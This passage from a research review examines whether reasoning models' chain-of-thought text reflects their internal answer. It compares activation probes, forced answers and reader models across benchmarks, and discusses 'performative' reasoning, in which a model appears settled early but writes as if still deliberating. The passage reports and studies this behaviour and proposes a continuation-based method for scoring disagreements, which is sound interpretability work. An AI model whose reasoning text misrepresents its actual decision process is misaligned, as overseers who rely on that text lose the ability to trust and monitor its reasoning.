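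Reader leakage is a problem again with oracles, because an oracle has the knowledge of a full language model and might recover the question from the activations and solve it. An oracle may also miss information in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* identifies cases in which a fine-tuned oracle fails to report a concept that the activations contain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the oracles' free-text replies in one test were too general to check, and notes that their training had not included calibration. A researcher would therefore need to test an oracle on traces with known eventual answers, especially wrong ones, before relying on its reports.

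### Checking what a head has learned

A head may predict the word the model is about to write instead of the answer it will finally give. Han and colleagues tested this with artificial puzzles that have several candidate answers. They used Qwen3.5-4B with its thinking mode off and kept only correct traces, which made the eventual and ground-truth labels identical. At the token just before the trace first named a wrong candidate, they trained one head to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer:

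| Target | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate named | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The head for the final answer was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before that answer first appeared in the trace's conclusion, 86% of the time one token before, and 39% of the time two tokens after. High accuracy just before an answer appears may therefore show only that the model is preparing to write it.

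In their experiment with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the order was reversed, and the final answer was easier to predict than the next letter mentioned. The model, task, positions and type of head all differed, and an attempt to separate the effects of these factors failed because some heads did not train properly. Researchers can check for this problem by training a second head to predict the next answer mentioned and comparing the two heads at the same positions.

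Above-chance accuracy from the question alone means something different for a head than for a reader. Boppana and colleagues' better probes were above chance while the model was still processing the question. A small probe has little ability to solve exam questions itself, so this result suggests that the reasoning model's activations carried information about its eventual answer letter before the trace began. A separate head trained only on the words of the question would show how much of the score comes from patterns in the questions themselves.

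Such patterns can also predict correctness. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that used activations from the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. This worked for trivia but less well for mathematics. To prevent a head from memorising individual questions, Subhnil and colleagues put all traces from a given problem in the same set, either training or validation.

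Simple features of the text can perform about as well as a trained head. Subhnil and colleagues built a classifier from eleven of them, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of self-checks. Its AUC for predicting the final answer's correctness was 0.78 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.77 for the larger one, against 0.81 for the head that used activations. For the smaller model, a head trained to find the step that made a trace unrecoverable did not beat a rule based only on trace length in any of ten runs.

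Training a head on shuffled labels shows what score to expect when it has nothing useful to learn. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe scored 28.24% after training on random labels, which is about chance. They take this as evidence that the probe reads out existing information rather than computing the answer. But training on random labels would stop any head from predicting answers to new questions, even a head capable of solving them, so this control cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

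Shuffled labels can still be partly predictable. When Han and colleagues shuffled the labels for the next option mentioned by a small DeepSeek-R1 model, the head scored 42.6%, not the third they had expected. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some letters more likely than others. The researchers also tested larger heads on their puzzles, using activations from before the reasoning began. As the heads grew, accuracy on the training data rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles never exceeded 19.3%, close to chance.

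A head trained on one set of problems can still rank answers well on another set while its probabilities become inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues' correctness probe for the 8-billion-parameter model transferred from MATH to the easier GSM8K with no loss of performance. On the harder AIME problems, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76. But its probabilities were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 3 on MATH, so a stopping threshold chosen on MATH would have been unreliable on AIME.

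## When does the text of a trace disagree with the answer extracted from it?

A head can be 90% confident of an option before the trace has favoured any option. Disagreements like this are the main evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that only looks like deliberation. But the text and the extracted answer can disagree in three ways, and only the unstated answer fits that description well:

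| Pattern | Text so far | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated answer | Reviews the options without favouring one | B, at every cut |
| Conflicting answer | "So there are 24 in total" | 18 |
| Intermediate value | "That makes 12," with cases left to count | 12 |

The intermediate value comes from the counting example, in which forced answering turns a partial count into an answer to the whole problem.

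### Three methods on the same traces

Boppana and colleagues looked for unstated answers in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At points throughout each trace, they compared the predictions of an attention probe, a forced answer and a reader model, and scored each against the letter the reasoning model eventually chose. They used 528 test questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, which usually require several steps of reasoning.

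On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were far more accurate than the reader early in the trace, but the gap later closed. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's GPQA traces, the probe and the forced answer both differed from the model's final answer letter 40% of the time.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. Informally, they define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the reader and one of the other two methods. Their performativity rate instead compares how fast the methods improve. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, take its slope in every 5% of the trace and average the differences:

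$$\text{rate} = \left|\,\text{average of}\left(\text{slope}_{\text{probe}} - \text{slope}_{\text{reader}}\right)\right|$$

They calculate a second rate with the forced answer in place of the probe:

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
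| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, the average difference in slope equals the total change in the gap. A rate of 0.417 then means the reader gained about 42 percentage points on the probe over the whole trace.

A constant gap would therefore give a rate of zero. That rate would suggest genuine reasoning even if the text lagged behind the probe throughout, with the probe 30 points ahead of the reader at every step. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond shows that the probe and the reader improved at about the same pace, but Boppana and colleagues report that the probe and the forced answer were still more accurate than the reader.

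They conclude that performative reasoning depends on task difficulty. The difference between the two benchmarks is large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of performative reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that how early the forced answer settled depended more on the model family than on task difficulty.

### Smaller models

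If hard questions lead to genuine reasoning, a smaller model should reason more genuinely about the same questions, because they are harder for it. To test this, Boppana and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They left out GPQA-Diamond because it was too difficult for these models.

The best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion and 88% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and reader was narrower for the smaller models, particularly in the first half, so Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models' text is more faithful. But the reader caught up with the probe faster on DeepSeek-R1's traces than on the smaller models'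 traces.

The size of the gap depends on the probe as well as the model, because a poor probe would also produce a small gap. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed at most layers, possibly because training was unstable. Han and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with a probe that could use only 64 tokens at a time. A quarter of the way through the trace, it predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common letter (26.7%). Boppana and colleagues' probe for the same model, which could use the whole prefix, averaged 64%.

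### Backtracking and second thoughts

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether a model's expressions of doubt are for show. They had their reader model label "inflection points", the steps at which a trace backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. They then separated out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% throughout. Of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, 215 met this condition.

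| Inflections per step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflections were about half as common in the high-confidence traces, which suggests that they often express real uncertainty. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. But if the two groups of DeepSeek-R1 traces were equally long on average, nearly a quarter of all inflections would fall in the high-confidence group.

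Part of the difference also follows from how the groups were formed. If a reconsideration lowers the probe's confidence below 90%, that trace no longer counts as high-confidence. Easy questions may also produce both high confidence and fewer reconsiderations, without one causing the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether inflections in the text occur near shifts in the probe's output. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the probe's leading answer changed by 20% between consecutive steps, then looked for inflections within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and inflections were weak predictors of later shifts on both benchmarks.

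For gpt-oss-120b, the main text reports the opposite order, with inflections tending to come before shifts. But an appendix reports that on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, it reports that inflections were more likely when there had been no shift. The results also changed substantially with the threshold and window length. An expression of doubt is therefore informative about the trace as a whole, but it doesn't reliably mark when the predicted answer changes.

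### Does the model know its answer and hide it?

One example from Boppana and colleagues supports this interpretation well. On a history question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the reasoning began and never changed. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

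Their probes were also well calibrated on MMLU-Redux, so early confidence of this kind was usually justified. The final answer can be predictable even before the trace mentions any option letter. In Han and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, the probe beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points at such positions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, add evidence that some of the text is unnecessary. They replaced the text of steps during which the internal probability of the correct answer hardly moved, and final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

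But part of the gap may come from the reader's instructions to be cautious. The reader could return "N/A", while the other two methods always chose a letter, so its early accuracy could be low even if the trace text reflected the model's current answer.

An early prediction may also show only that the question is easy. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probes predicted five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their activations before any reasoning. The probes' AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped the models most. The history question may be similar to the anachronism questions, since B would be easy to predict early if the model chose it in every attempt.

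Bulut shows that much of an early signal can come from the question alone. Using public data with 256 attempts by a small DeepSeek-R1 model at each of 128 maths problems, Bulut rebuilt a type of early probe that predicts whether an attempt will succeed. The probe worked on the pooled problems, but mostly because it picked up differences between problems, and it was much less able to predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed. In a separate test on traces from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted an attempt's success from the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This reached an AUC of 0.873 without using the trace, which is within the range of published probes.

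Bulut's probes predicted success rather than a particular answer, but the same check would work for answers. Researchers could collect several traces that answer one question differently and test whether the probe can predict early the answer each trace will reach.

**The answer can still change** after the probe makes a confident prediction. Another example from Boppana and colleagues asks for the output of a Python 3 command. The probe favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model reviewed the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Such cases are compatible with good calibration, since a well-calibrated probe is wrong in about one in ten predictions made at 90% confidence.

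A forced answer can stay the same over many cuts and still change later. In one trace from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, a small DeepSeek-R1 model gave 37 at ten consecutive cuts and later reached the correct answer, 46. In 736 of that model's 1,500 traces on MATH-500, the forced answer stayed the same for a while and then changed, and 84.2% of those traces ended with the correct answer.

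The study also tried two differently worded stop prompts on the same prefixes. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had firmly settled on an answer, both prompts should usually have returned it. Two people also classified 134 cases in which the system had stopped on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in 24.6% of cases and had not yet converged in 56.7%. They classed the other 18.7% as artefacts of the answer format.

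These results come from maths problems and a small model, so they may not carry over to multiple-choice questions and larger models. On recall questions like the history example, DeepSeek-R1's early answer is probably the one it would give in almost any circumstances. The model isn't necessarily hiding that answer. Boppana and colleagues say that by "performative" they don't mean deceptive. They point out that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model. Such training gives the model no particular reason to announce an answer early or to stop checking it.

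### When the text states a different answer

Researchers can create conflicting answers by editing the conclusion of a trace. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) did this and checked whether the model's answer followed the new conclusion. The answer did so more often when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write an explanation first. Smaller models were more likely to follow a conclusion that the edited text simply stated, while larger models were more likely to follow edits that were logically plausible.

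In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, most forced answers repeated an inserted wrong value, but most free continuations rejected it. So when a forced answer agrees with the text, the model may have copied the text because it had no room to check it.

When the text of a trace and the extracted answer disagree, the extracted answer sometimes reflects the reasoning better. *TrAC* (2026), a method for estimating whether a model's answer is right, gives an invented example. A completed trace ends with "Dividing both sides by 3 gives x - 2 = 8," and the model then answers 8, which is the value of x - 2, not x. When the researchers append "The final answer is" to the trace, the model gives 10, the correct value of x.

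Conflicts between two named answers are hard to count. Li and colleagues examined traces from nine models on seven benchmarks. After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted a probability above 0.3 as internal commitment. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average.

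Sorting the disagreements into overlapping types produced 168,302 labels. "Confabulated steps", in which the internal probability barely changed, made up 58.0%, and "contradictory states", in which the two measures disagreed strongly, made up 15.5%.

In a contradictory state, the text and the activations differ on whether the model has reached the correct answer. Conflicts between two wrong answers are therefore missed. If the correct answer is 18, the text states 24 and the activations favour 12, the step would count as agreement because neither the text nor the activations indicate 18. On multiple-choice questions, the text may also contain the correct answer only because the model has listed the options. To find real conflicts, researchers would need to record which answer the text states and which the extraction returns.

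### The last number is not the current answer

In the alternating sum from Wang and Zhu's study, the correct answer was −50. The forced answer stayed at 50 through 80% of the trace, even though all eight continuations from the first tenth had reached −50. So an extracted answer can be stable and still differ from the one the reasoning is likely to reach.

Some intermediate values also recur across traces of the same maths problem. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* compared the traces' mid-guesses, which are confident forced answers that differ from the eventual one. For gpt-oss-20b, the typical overlap between two traces was 0.71, where 1 means the two sets of mid-guesses are identical. This could be because the traces share necessary steps or tempting mistakes.

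Reading numbers directly from the text leads to the same error. Zhai and colleagues tested a rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. On 450 MATH-500 traces, the rule cut the average length from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. Zhai and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 routinely restates intermediate quantities before its final calculation.

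In the counting example, the trace might follow "That makes 12" with "So the numbers that contain a zero come to 12." The rule would stop there and return 12. Repetition shows that the model is using the number, perhaps only for the next step.

A better rule would be to take the latest proposed answer, excluding partial results. Most traces in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* contained only one distinct proposed answer, so the latest proposal is much more informative than the latest number. But it can still be wrong: *Drop the Act* describes a school maths problem in which the model first answered 1,200, then subtracted a dragon's reach and corrected its answer to 200.

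Han and colleagues tested whether changing the candidate a model is about to mention also changes its final answer. In puzzle traces from Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the activations just before the model mentioned one candidate with activations from just before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the new activations came from a random position. But the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that a model can discuss a candidate without becoming more likely to choose it.

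### Scoring each disagreement by its continuations

An average gap between a probe and a reader mixes all these cases together. Researchers could instead examine individual disagreements by checking where the model goes from the same prefix:

1. Record the answer that the text proposes, $T$, or "none", and the extracted answer, $E$.
2. Sample at least 16 free continuations with the original sampling settings and limit on total length, and group their final answers.
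3. Sample as many fresh attempts from the question alone, with the same limit on total length.
4. Compare how often the two sets reach $T$, $E$ or another answer.

| Most continuations reach | Most fresh attempts reach | What the disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | Another answer, or no clear favourite | The prefix has moved the model towards $E$ before the text proposes it |
| $E$ | $E$ | $E$ predicts the outcome, but the question alone may explain why |
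| $T$ | Any answer | The text is the better guide |
| Another answer | Any answer | $E$ may be an intermediate value or a product of the stop prompt |
| No clear favourite | Any answer | The outcome is still open |

A case in the first row is the strongest evidence for an unstated answer that depends on the trace. The history question would probably fall in the second row. In the counting example, $T$ is "none" and $E$ is 12, but 14 of the 16 continuations reach 18, so it belongs in the fourth row. The forced answer of 4 in Wang and Zhu's nested-function problem belongs there too, because all eight continuations reached 256.

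This scoring does not use the correct answer. Wang and Zhu found 2,912 cases in which the continuations largely agreed, and in 63 of those cases the continuations agreed on a wrong answer. A method that predicted the wrong answer in those cases should still get credit, because that is the answer the model was heading toward.

Researchers need to set the threshold for "most" in advance. With 16 continuations, 12 would be a reasonable minimum. If the model were evenly split between two answers, one of them would still reach 12 about 8% of the time, so borderline cases need more samples.

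The main obstacle is the amount of sampling required. Sampling 16 continuations at 20 points in each of Boppana and colleagues' 528 MMLU-Redux traces would take about 169,000 continuations per model. A random sample of 200 disagreements would need only 3,200 continuations and 3,200 fresh attempts.

The length of the continuations is also worth recording. If a continuation states $E$ within a sentence or two, the model had probably almost reached that answer by the cut, but if the continuation is long, the model may have worked it out afterwards.
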